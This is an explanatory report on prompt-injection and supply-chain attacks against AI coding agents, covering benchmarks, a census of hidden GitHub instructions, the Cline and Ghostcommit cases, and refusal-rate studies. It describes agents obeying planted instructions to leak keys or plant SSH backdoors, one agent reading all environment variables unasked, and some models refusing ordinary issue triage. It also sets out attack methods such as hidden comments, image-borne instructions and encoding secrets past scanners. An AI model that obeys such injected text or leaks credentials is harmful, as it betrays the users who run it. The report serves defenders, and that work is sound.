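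Singh, Yang and Chen (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, tested commercial products instead of research agents. They gave malicious issues to Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, running GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 66.5% of the issues got past all the safeguards. The unsafe actions included installing packages and making changes that preserve access, though not all were backdoors. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* points out that all 696 issues were variants of six originals from two projects, so the rate could be quite different for a broader set of issues.

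The highest success rates come from an attack that starts with the project's code. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a program that hides malicious code where an agent is likely to run it while doing a normal task. The hidden code plants the backdoor when it runs, so the agent doesn't have to write one. If the target agent notices the code, the program uses the agent's reasoning to improve the disguise and tries again.

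This program eventually planted a backdoor in 130 of the 136 pairings of project and agent it tried. It succeeded in all 34 projects with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. These rates apply to an attacker who can practise on the target agent, which took about five trials per project on average. When the researchers replayed the successful backdoor attacks on other combinations of agent and model, the average success rate fell to 36%. Against Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the rate was between 9% and 36%, depending on which agent the attack originally targeted.

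An attacker who doesn't know which agent the victim uses is much less likely to succeed. But a public project's workflow file usually shows which agent it starts, and the attacker can often practise on the same product.

The same program succeeded much less often at stealing data, in 74 of 132 attempts. Yang and colleagues explain that code for stealing data has to contact an outside address, which gives the agent something suspicious to notice. A backdoor can sit in the project without contacting anyone until the attacker decides to use it.

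## How often do these attacks happen outside research?

Real attacks on coding agents happen, but the kind that is easiest to count, hidden text on GitHub, is rare. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Nineteen of these tried to steal the agent's secrets, and 24 targeted an agent run by the project's own maintainers.

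### How the census worked

The researchers collected every public issue and pull request opened from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all. They also used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, to go back to August 2025 and include comments. GH Archive is far from complete. In August 2026, it held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own collection.

In a trial on one month of data, a search for suspicious phrases produced 123 matches, but 116 were false alarms, such as ordinary English sentences and security reports that quoted an attack. The researchers looked for hidden text instead. Most agents receive HTML comments, like the one Guan used against Copilot, so the researchers' program extracted these and found hidden text in 4.9 million items. Two language models then filtered the items in turn, leaving 13,141 that seemed to address an agent.

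More than half of those came entirely from templates, the forms that projects give contributors to fill in. GitHub copies a template's hidden notes into every new issue, so the contributor appears to have written them. The researchers read the remaining 5,251 items by hand and kept 2,281. Two-thirds of these were messages from projects to their own agents. Only 2% were attacks, which Nakibly and Babo define as text meant to make another party's agent act against that party.

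The second model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but reading by hand confirmed only 32 of them. It also turned up 11 real attacks to which the model had given a milder label. Nobody read the items that the models had discarded, so the census may have missed some attacks.

### What the attackers wanted

| Goal | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | A bug report told the agent that finds duplicate issues for Google's Gemini CLI to encode its GitHub token and store it where a later step might publish it |
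| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | An issue required any agent that worked on it to "star" (publicly endorse) all of the author's projects first |
| Falsify the agent's verdict | 8 | A note to the agent that screens issues for a Microsoft project claimed that the issue had already passed review |

One of the side jobs was a small backdoor. The owner of a Discord game bot has a coding agent build features that players request. One player's request for a new command also asked the agent to give that player a million points whenever anyone used the command, and to keep this secret during review.

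Some attackers had prepared carefully. In nine of the 43 attacks, they named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which they could only have learned from the project's workflow files. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

Probably far fewer than 43 malicious people were behind the 43 attacks. One account filed the same side-job issue in eleven of its own repositories. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers prefer for proving that an attack ran, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 openly declared tests but kept these six because such services can also receive real secrets.

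Maintainers rarely removed the attack text. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, and only one of the attacked projects had deleted the item. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but agents can still read closed issues.

### Why one in 3.3 million is not a team's risk

The rate is the number of attacks per item, and many of those items presumably belong to projects with no agent to attack. Google's Gemini CLI project received four of the attacks between March and August 2026, while almost every other project received none. The team with the date bug can't use the census to estimate how many attacks to expect on a project that lets an agent read strangers' issues, because nobody counted those projects.

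The census also covers only hidden text. It leaves out instructions in a visible title, like the one in Guan's "Comment and Control" attack on Claude, and anything in source code, commit messages or rule files. The true number of injection attempts on GitHub must be higher than 43, but the census doesn't show how much higher.

The attacks also show no clear trend. The complete collection contains 15 from June, 5 from July, 8 from August and 4 from September, and most of June's came from the single account that posted the eleven identical issues. Over the same months, friendly hidden messages from projects to their own agents became five times as common. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such messages that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could imitate one, though Nakibly and Babo did not see anyone try.

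### Would the attacks have worked?

The researchers replayed all 43 attacks against five models. Each model received a short description of its job, the issue's title and text, and four fake tools, including one for running commands. The researchers recorded which tool calls each model requested but did not carry them out.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, complied with eight attacks (19%): four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets and four of the eight attempts to falsify a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) complied with none. Luna's result may be the most relevant for agents that have to read every new issue, because small models are a natural choice for that job.

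Some of the resistance came from models returning no answer, which stops the attack but also leaves the issue unsorted. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 22 of the 43 runs, and Sonnet did in 16. A few of these refusals happened even when the researchers had removed the hidden text.

No model complied once the HTML comments were removed. This is unsurprising, because the census included only attacks in hidden text, and in issues and pull requests it searched only for HTML comments. The result suggests that a simple filter would have stopped every attack the researchers found in issues and pull requests, although it would also delete the projects' own hidden messages. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it.

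The replay gives at best a rough idea of the danger. Each model had one try at each attack, and the researchers judged attacks that needed several steps on the first step alone. Zero successes in 43 tries would also be unsurprising if the true success rate were a few per cent. The researchers wrote the agents' job descriptions themselves, and a real project's prompt could make its agent easier or harder to fool.

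### The Cline theft

The best-documented real theft through an injected agent happened at Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, Cline set up a workflow in which Claude sorted new GitHub issues. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply to that or several later messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

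Khan's account, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), explains how an attacker could use this job to reach secrets it didn't hold. The job held only a key for Claude and a GitHub token that Cline had restricted. But it shared a cache, files GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who got Claude to run a command could plant files in the cache, and the nightly job would load them while it held Cline's publishing tokens. Khan tried the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command every time.

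Someone else used the idea before Khan published it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used GH Archive to recover a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened on Cline's real repository on 28 January. The issue's title contained instructions copied from Khan's tests, which had been in a public repository. Over the following days, several nightly jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of a poisoned cache. On 10 February, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working publishing credentials for Cline.

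Cline had started replacing its credentials the day before, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. According to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), it was downloaded about 4,000 times.

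Nobody has fully confirmed that the thief got the token through the injection. Bargury treats the January issue as the entry point. Khan calls the issue-sorting job the most obvious path but wasn't certain. Rizwan describes both the flaw and the misuse of the token without saying that one led to the other. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". The copied text and the timing make injection by far the most likely explanation.

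Bargury also suspects that the thief was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the same account had just been testing a repository that another company had set up for bug hunters. So even this case may not have been malicious. The census would not have counted it, because the instructions were in the issue's visible title.

### Thefts that needed no injection

Attackers have stolen many more secrets with ordinary malware, some of which has used coding agents. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software. Nx was downloaded 4.6 million times a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). The malicious versions were available for just over five hours, according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), which is named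 after the repositories where the attackers put the stolen data.

When a developer installed the package, a script immediately checked whether the computer had the command-line agents for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, as Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* explains. If so, it asked them to find cryptocurrency wallets, access tokens, .env files and private keys, which Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* lists among the malware's targets. The malware then used the victims' own GitHub tokens to post the results in public repositories. Hive Pro counts over 20,000 stolen files and more than 1,700 affected users.

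The attackers instructed the agents directly. Their code was already running on the computer, and it started the agents with permission checks turned off. The malware also collected environment variables, and the totals don't show how much of the stolen data came from the agents. The attackers had got in with a stolen npm token. PCrisk's *AI-Driven Supply Chain Attack On Nx Dubbed s1ngularity*, citing Wiz, traces the theft of the token to a misconfigured GitHub workflow component.

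Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* groups this attack with the compromise of Amazon's Q Developer extension in July 2025. In the campaigns Wiz describes, the attacker's payload contains prompts for a language model, and the victim's machine carries out the model's answer. These attacks begin with tampered software, so filtering issues and comments would not stop them.

Attackers can also steal keys from the records an agent leaves behind. In *An update on our recent security incident* (13 November 2026), Cursor traced a break-in to an access key it had issued to Fireworks AI, which runs models for Cursor. The key gave access to old session traces, which record what coding agents had read and done, and some of them still contained credentials. Cursor estimated that these credentials belonged to less than 0.01% of its customers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*.

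The attacker never had to fool a model. A small number of stolen credentials gave access to several of Cursor's internal tools, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put a doctored copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. The copy added the attacker's key to the authorized_keys file, the SSH backdoor described earlier. It also sent back the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026).

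Conventional thefts have been far larger than any that researchers have traced to injection. In March 2026, a criminal group put malware into LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI models. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers collected 433,909 files of secrets and other data in a window of roughly 40 minutes. In October and early November, at least 14 platforms for AI developers reported security incidents, many targeting stored environment variables. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites Wiz's finding that in two cases somebody tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes. The thieves later ran up more than $100,000 of model use at list prices.

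### Leaks with no attacker

Agents also expose secrets without being asked. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from the security company NordLayer in which a coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions. Whatever it read would normally have gone to the model's provider as well.

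That is a single anecdote, but the security company Apiiro has counted a related kind of leak. Claude Code asks before it runs most commands, and a user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code may then save the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. If the user publishes the file on GitHub with the rest of the project, the password becomes public. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro found 1,379 secrets in public copies of this file, and 2,539 when it also counted those in older versions, shared settings and saved conversations.

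Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created and published these files by hand, because Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file when it creates it. However, that setting isn't shared with the project, so it applies only on that developer's machine. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* adds that Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, so the agent was involved in about half the cases, even if a person approved the commit.

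Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, but GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked credentials, did. It found 31,088 credentials in the same kind of file, of which 5,343 were still valid, according to 一色 (Isshiki) in *Claude Code「今後確認しない」の意外なワナ*. The gap between the two companies' totals suggests that the count depends heavily on what a scanner treats as a secret. Both totals are far above the 19 attempted thefts in the GitHub census, but they count exposed credentials, not attempts to steal them. Exposed credentials do no harm until somebody uses them, and neither company counted how many had been used.

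Isshiki recounts that a coding agent at Together AI, which runs AI models for other companies, committed a credential to a public repository. An automated scan caught the mistake and the company withdrew the commit, but an outsider had already copied the credential and used it to download a sample of customers' prompts. The outsider then searched the prompts for more credentials and tested five, all of them decoys that a security company had planted. Together AI has not published how long the credential was exposed or how many customers the theft affected.

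## How far can the model's own refusals be relied on?

In April 2025, Radosevich and Halloran asked the language models Claude 3.7 and Llama-3.3-70B to plant backdoors and steal keys using the tools of ordinary MCP servers. The models refused some requests and carried out others that would have done the same damage. Their refusals depended on details that had little to do with the harm. Both models are long out of date, but later researchers have kept finding versions of the same problem.

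### Refusals that depended on wording

In one test, the researchers asked Claude to add a line to the user's shell start-up file that would let anyone who could reach the computer run commands on it. When they disguised the line in a numeric code, Claude decoded it, explained that it would open a backdoor, and refused. When they wrote essentially the same line in plain text, Claude mentioned the risk and added it anyway.

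Claude would have treated both requests alike if it had judged the command by its effect, but it seems to have responded more to the disguise than to the backdoor. It was just as inconsistent with requests for immediate remote access, refusing one and completing another without mentioning security.

The refusals of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, depended even more on wording. It refused when a request contained an openly hostile phrase, such as "hack" or "steal", and complied when the researchers removed only that phrase. It added the line to the start-up file after noting that people could misuse it. It raised no concern about several requests to collect credentials. Meta had tested the model extensively for safety before releasing it, but not with MCP tools.

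Radosevich and Halloran acknowledge that these attacks are a modest threat outside shared offices, because the attacker has to be at the victim's keyboard. They removed that limit by putting the instructions in a document. In this test, the user had loaded files into a searchable database, and one file contained an attacker's instructions on the topic "MCP". When the user asked Claude to search for that topic and act on the results, Claude found the instructions, searched the environment variables for keys to OpenAI and Hugging Face (a site for sharing models), and posted both keys in a Slack channel that notified the whole company. In another run, a poisoned document led Claude to add the attacker's key to the authorized_keys file.

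The user made this easier by telling Claude to act on whatever the search returned. Asking only for a summary might have been safer.

Radosevich and Halloran conclude that a developer who tests an agent with a malicious request and sees the model refuse may decide that the agent is safe, when a slightly different request would have worked. They recommend that developers also fix the MCP servers, and they built a scanner to find the flaws. Their evidence is a set of individual demonstrations, so it shows that a refusal can mislead but not how often it does.

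### Requests that sound harmless

In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) set out to measure how reliably models refuse "falsely benign" requests, which ask for something harmful in a casual tone, without the words that usually trigger a refusal. In one example, the user asks for a quick look at a server's logs and adds that they might contain hints about credentials.

The paper also shows that such a request can reach an agent from the open web. An attacker put instructions at the bottom of a page with a recipe for vegan black bean chili. The user asked Claude 3.7 to store the page in a database, and later asked a question about MCP that led Claude to retrieve the instructions. Claude followed them and gave the attacker access to the machine. In one of the two such attacks, Claude recognised that the instructions were malicious but carried them out anyway.

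To build a dataset, Halloran started with about 34,000 entries from the CVE catalogue of known software flaws. A language model turned each entry into a series of commands and checked whether an agent could achieve the same result with a common set of file tools. That left 1,150 attacks, and the model wrote a friendly request for each. Halloran used 1,035 of them for training and 115 for testing. The dataset also contains ordinary requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

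The models received each test request as if the user had typed it. The results therefore show how often a model refuses a suspicious request, but not how often it ignores instructions in someone else's text while doing another task. Some of the refusals counted as correct are also debatable, since a system administrator may search a log for credentials in order to remove them.

### Strict, majority and mean refusal rates

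A model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Halloran sent each request ten times and calculated three rates. In the formulas below, N is the number of malicious requests, m is the number of tries for each, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if the model refused request i on try j and 0 if it didn't. The last column works through an invented example with four requests, which a model refuses 10, 9, 6 and 2 times out of ten.

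| Rate | What it counts | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Requests that the model refused on every try | (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ rᵢⱼ | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Majority | Requests that the model refused on more than half of the tries | (1/N) × number of i with Σⱼ rᵢⱼ > m/2 | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Mean | Single tries that ended in a refusal | (1/Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ | 27 of 40, or 67.5% |

The strict rate can never be higher than the other two, and it matters most when a single success is enough, as it is for someone stealing a key. After Halloran improved one model's defences, its majority refusal rate was 99.1% and its mean was 97%. Its strict rate was 79.8%, so about one request in five got through at least once in ten tries.

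Halloran tested eight small open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Before any improvement, the best of them, Llama-3.1-8B, strictly refused 23.8% of the requests, and the average was 8.5%. The models behind commercial coding agents are much larger, so a team can't use these figures to predict how its own agent would do.

### What training and examples added

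Halloran tried to teach the models to refuse with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request and makes it more likely to give the preferred one. For each malicious request, the preferred answer was a refusal and the other was the series of tool calls that would carry out the attack. After this training, the best model strictly refused only 34% of the test requests.

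The rates for individual models are safer to use than the paper's averages for this step, which are inconsistent. The averages fall from 8.5% before training to 6.7% after it, although Halloran reports an average improvement of 87%. Both could be true, because large relative gains by the weakest models can coexist with a lower overall average. But 6.7% can't be the ordinary average of eight models, because the paper gives two of the trained models rates of about 34% and 23.9%, which would bring the average to 7.2% even if the other six had strictly refused nothing.

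Halloran's own method, RAG-Pref, changes the prompt and leaves the model as it is. When a request arrives, a program finds the most similar entries in two collections, one of examples to follow and one of examples to avoid. It adds these to the prompt, with an instruction identifying which to follow and which to avoid. With RAG-Pref, Llama-3.1-8B strictly refused 73.4% of the requests. Combining RAG-Pref with training produced the 79.8% refusal rate mentioned above. The models still accepted almost all of the ordinary requests.

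Halloran (2026) revised this work in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, with five models and a second training method. The table shows mean refusal rates, using the better of the two training methods for each model.

| Model | Unchanged | Trained | With examples | Trained, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 47% | 63% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 45% | 95% | 97% |
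| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 40% | 28% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 19% | 64% | 68% |

Training alone never raised a model above 47%. It barely helped the two DeepSeek models, which are reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The examples helped every model, and preparing the collections for the largest one took about six seconds, compared with 13.3 hours of training.

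The revised paper's main results are mean rates only, although the 2025 version warned that mean rates "drastically oversell security". In that version, the largest DeepSeek model with examples had a mean rate of 64.3% but a strict rate of 19.3%. The strict rate corresponding to the 64% in the table is probably lower by a similar amount.

Halloran also offers a mathematical argument for including the examples to avoid. Let X be the request, Y the model's response, and Z⁺ and Z⁻ the examples to follow and to avoid. Halloran proves that I(Y; Z⁻ | X, Z⁺) > 0, which means the examples to avoid give information about the response that the request and the examples to follow don't. However, the proof assumes that the model's responses change with the examples in its prompt, which is close to assuming the result. It also doesn't show that the responses improve. The evidence for that comes from the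 measured refusal rates.

Those rates may overstate how well the defense works. The same process produced the test attacks and the examples, so the program could usually find a similar example for each test request. A new kind of attack might have no close match. The collection of examples is also public, and Halloran leaves attacks by someone who knows its contents to future work.

### What repeated attempts do to a good refusal rate

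If a model refuses an attack 90% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker with ten tries therefore succeeds at least once about 65% of the time.

A much better model might comply only 1% of the time, but an attacker who tried 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each try and n is the number of tries.

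An attacker could make the hundred tries by posting a hundred issues on one project, although a maintainer would probably notice and block the account. They could also post the same issue once on each of a hundred projects. The chance that at least one project loses its keys is then 63%, while the risk to any single project is still 1%. An attacker who doesn't care whose keys they get therefore has better odds than one with a particular target.

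The same arithmetic limits what a small test can establish. If the tries were independent, a model that complied 1% of the time would have about a 65% chance of complying with none of the 43 attacks in the census replay.

If each try had the same independent chance of refusal, the DeepSeek model with a mean refusal rate of 64.3% would strictly refuse only about 1% of the requests (0.643¹⁰ ≈ 0.012). Halloran measured 19.3%, probably because some requests are much easier to refuse than others. For example, a model that always refuses half of the requests and refuses the other half 80% of the time has a mean refusal rate of 90%, as in the first calculation, but its strict rate over ten tries is about 55% instead of 35%.

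The simple formula therefore overstates the danger when an attacker picks one request blindly and keeps repeating it. But an attacker can usually change the request. In the last example, an attacker who finds the weaker half gets through on one try in five, twice the average rate, and has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An average over a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how a model would do against its worst case.

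### The same model in a different harness

A refusal rate depends on the harness as well as the model, because the harness supplies much of the prompt and controls which tools the model can use. In the 2025 tests of poisoned rule files, switching editors reversed which of two models carried out more attacks.

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison. The researchers hid malicious code in a build file or test file in copies of 20 real projects, then asked coding agents to install a project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. If the code ran, it sent a file from the machine to the researchers' server, which recorded the theft. The agents could run any command without asking for permission.

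The table covers the runs where the researchers gave the agents no extra instructions. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with models from different companies.

| Harness and model | Data stolen | Agent warned the user | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 10.5% | 36.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 12.8% | 29.1% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 20.6% |
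| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0% |

With GPT-5.4, thefts were about three times as common in Codex as in OpenCode. The model warned users less often in OpenCode, so the lower theft rate there doesn't show that it was more careful. OpenCode also completed fewer tasks, and an agent that does less work is less likely to run the poisoned file. Per completed task, there were 0.61 thefts in Codex and 0.37 in OpenCode, a ratio of about 1.6. This adjustment is rough, because another table in the paper gives a different completion rate, 64.3%, for Codex with GPT-5.4 under the same conditions.

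Claude Code's result is harder to interpret. The researchers call this combination the most resistant, but they recorded no completed tasks in 610 runs. Either the agent did very little or something went wrong with the scoring.

Other results from the same study support the idea that an agent can avoid an attack by doing less. In the main experiment, 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, the theft rate fell from 25.8% to 20.5% when the user's request was short and vague. In one pair of runs on the same project, the agent ran six test commands after a normal request but only two after a short one, and in the second case it never reached the poisoned tests.

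The type of job made a much larger difference. When the user asked the agent to run the tests, data was stolen in 45.5% of runs and the agent gave a warning in only 9.4%. When the user asked it to install the project, data was stolen in 24.9% of runs and the agent gave a warning in 34.9%. The agent usually read the poisoned file in both cases. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it treated build files as something to check and test files as something to run.

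Written security rules did little to prevent thefts. When researchers added them to a typical set of instructions, warnings rose from 10.1% to 14.8% of runs, but thefts fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, which could be chance. The agent often gave its warning only after the malicious code had run, which was too late to stop the keys from leaking but still let the owner know to replace them.

### Ghostcommit

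An attack called Ghostcommit produced an even sharper contrast between tools. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* credits it to Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City. They disclosed it on 11 July 2026 under the title *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.*

The attacker first opens a pull request that adds an AGENTS.md file and an image containing the instructions. The file directs the agent to the image. Human reviewers rarely open images in a pull request, and the AI review tools Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip them by default. The researchers also examined 6,480 pull requests from 300 very active public projects and found that 73% of those merged had received no substantive review from a person or a bot.

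Nothing happens after the merge until a developer asks a coding agent for routine work. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the image and follows the instructions to copy the contents of the .env file into the new code in encoded form. Secret scanners don't recognise the result. Once the developer publishes the code, the attacker can decode the keys.

Cursor and Google's Antigravity leaked the secrets with several models. Claude Code refused, even when running a model that had leaked them in another tool. NSFOCUS concludes that the design of a tool's security boundaries matters more than the model's alignment, or how well training has made it behave as intended.

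Claude Code stopped the Ghostcommit attack because the model refused. Presumably the harness changed the model's behaviour, perhaps through its standing instructions, rather than simply blocking a command. This is a good reason to test a model inside the harness that the team will use, but it is weaker evidence that refusals don't matter. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes the attack as a proof of concept, and NSFOCUS reports no success rates, so Claude Code's refusal could also be less dependable than it looks.

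*GitInject* (2026) tested automated workflow configurations for agents from four AI providers under realistic conditions and documented eleven attacks. Every provider was vulnerable to at least one type of attack with its default settings. The most serious flaws came from the way CI systems handle credentials and configuration files and didn't depend on how a particular model behaved, so a model that refuses more often would not fix them.

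### Attackers who adapt

Most of the refusal rates above come from attacks that researchers wrote in advance, but a real attacker can revise an attack after seeing how the agent responds. The Trojan Horse experiments give some idea of how much this helps. Attacks that the program had refined using the target agent's own reasoning nearly always planted a backdoor, but the same attacks worked only about a third of the time against other combinations of agent and model.

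A refusal that explains what looked suspicious helps an honest user understand the problem, but it also shows an attacker what to change. Hiding the explanation would only slow the attacker down, because they can usually still see whether the agent complied.

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that begins when a user asks an agent to check someone else's software library for security flaws. The attacker has scattered instructions through the library's source code, and they lead the agent to run the attacker's commands on the user's machine. The attack worked in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and in Codex with GPT-5.5. It needed no plugin, MCP server or configuration file.

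The agents were running in Claude Code's "auto-mode" and Codex's "auto-review", which let them run commands without asking the user to approve each one. The AI Now Institute showed that the attack is possible but did not show how often it works. Its demonstration also shows that an agent told to look for security problems won't necessarily treat the code's contents with suspicion.

### What better models change

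The case for relying on models' refusals is stronger than it was in 2025, when a plainly worded request was enough to make Claude 3.7 install a backdoor. In the 2026 census replay, four of the five models complied with none of the real attacks. But progress has been uneven. In Codex, data thefts were as common with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5.4.

Better refusals matter a great deal to an ordinary project. Suppose a small team's agent meets five attacks in a year. If each has a 10% chance of working, the team has a 41% chance of losing its keys. If better training lowers the chance per attack to 0.1%, the risk for the year drops to 0.5%, which many teams would accept. The same improvement does less for a popular project, or for the makers of a tool with many thousands of users. Over 1,000 independent tries, a success rate of 0.1% still gives the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

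Refusal can also take the purpose of an action into account, which no rule about files or network addresses can do. Adding a key to the authorized_keys file is routine when a new colleague needs access to a server, but it is a backdoor when the request comes from a stranger's bug report. The command may look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires understanding what the user wanted.

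The model often lacks the information it needs to decide whether to refuse. It has to work out who wrote each piece of text and what the user approved, using a prompt that the attacker may have helped to write. Sometimes there is no visible bad intent. The bug report that asked for an extra helper function read like ordinary maintenance work, and the poisoned test files in the study by Zhu and colleagues ran because the user had asked for the tests to run. A more capable model may catch more of these attacks, but that requires reviewing code for hidden flaws, which is harder than refusing an obviously malicious instruction.

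Even if refusal rates became very high, an attacker who finds wording that works against one team could try it on many others, because thousands of teams use the same few models, often in the same harness. The attack success rate measured in earlier tests would then no longer reflect the risk. Developers can retrain the model or update the harness, but keys that have already leaked remain usable until their owners replace them.

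There is still a case against relying on the model's refusals alone, though it is narrower now that refusals have improved. It is strongest for secrets, because a team can often keep them away from the agent. It is weaker for backdoors, because the model's refusal to write one is among the few protections that act before the code exists.

Imperfect refusals are worth much more with a second barrier behind them. Suppose a model complies with 1% of attacks and a separate control stops 99% of those. Only one attack in 10,000 then succeeds, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls from 63% to about 1%. This works only if the two barriers fail for different reasons. A model and a firewall plausibly do, since clever wording doesn't change which addresses the firewall allows, but two language models that read the same text are less likely to, because wording that misleads one may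 well mislead the other.

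## Who should decide whether a tool call runs?

If the model requests a harmful tool call, the permission layer can still refuse it. That decision can come from rules written beforehand, a person at the keyboard, a second model, or a program that enforces a policy for the task. These four would treat the stranger's report about the date bug quite differently.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

In Claude Code, a permission rule names a tool and usually a pattern for the calls it covers. An allow rule lets those calls run without approval, an ask rule makes the harness ask the user first, and a deny rule blocks them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. The model takes no part in this check, so a planted instruction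 can't change the result by persuading the model.

Suppose the team's project uses npm, a tool for running JavaScript projects, and the job runs Claude Code with three rules.

| Rule | Purpose | Effect in the date-bug job |
|---|---|---|
| Allow `Bash(npm test *)` | Run the tests without approval | The tests run, including any code the agent has just added to them |
| Ask `Bash(git push *)` | Have a person check each push | Nobody is there to answer |
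| Deny `Read(./.env)` | Keep the agent out of the file that holds secrets | The file-reading tool can't open the file, but a program started from the shell can |

The "Bash" tool runs shell commands, which the harness can check only by their text. The harness splits a compound command into parts and removes certain wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit on another command. Then it compares each part with the rules. It blocks the whole command if any part is forbidden, and an allow rule works only if the harness can clear every part.

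An agent can start the same program in several ways, and a rule based on a pattern matches only some of them. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to restrict a download program to GitHub's addresses, and says the rule can miss a request with an extra option or a link that redirects. It also warns in its documentation that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

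Anthropic has added many special cases to catch what simple patterns miss. For example, Claude Code normally runs the command that lists active programs without asking for permission, but it asks first when an option could make the command print environment variables. It also asks before running any command longer than 10,000 characters. Each of these checks makes sense, but together they resemble Tymshare's rules, in which Hardy counted fourteen "ands" and "ors". The list grows as people find new cases, and it can't cover the ones nobody has thought of.

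### Two ways to read the same file

Anthropic's sample settings include a rule that denies reading the .env file. This may not be enough. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through the shell and the programs it starts, and that a control on one path doesn't automatically cover the other. Teaching slides from UT Austin likewise note that a deny rule stops the file-reading tool from opening a user's private login keys but doesn't constrain a shell command once it is running.

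Microsoft found that Anthropic's component for GitHub workflows could run shell commands in isolation, with secrets removed from their environment, but its file-reading tool ran inside the main process without those protections. Microsoft's researchers planted instructions that led Claude to read its own API key with that tool and alter the key before printing it, so GitHub's secret scanner missed it. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and six days later Anthropic stopped the tool from opening sensitive system files.

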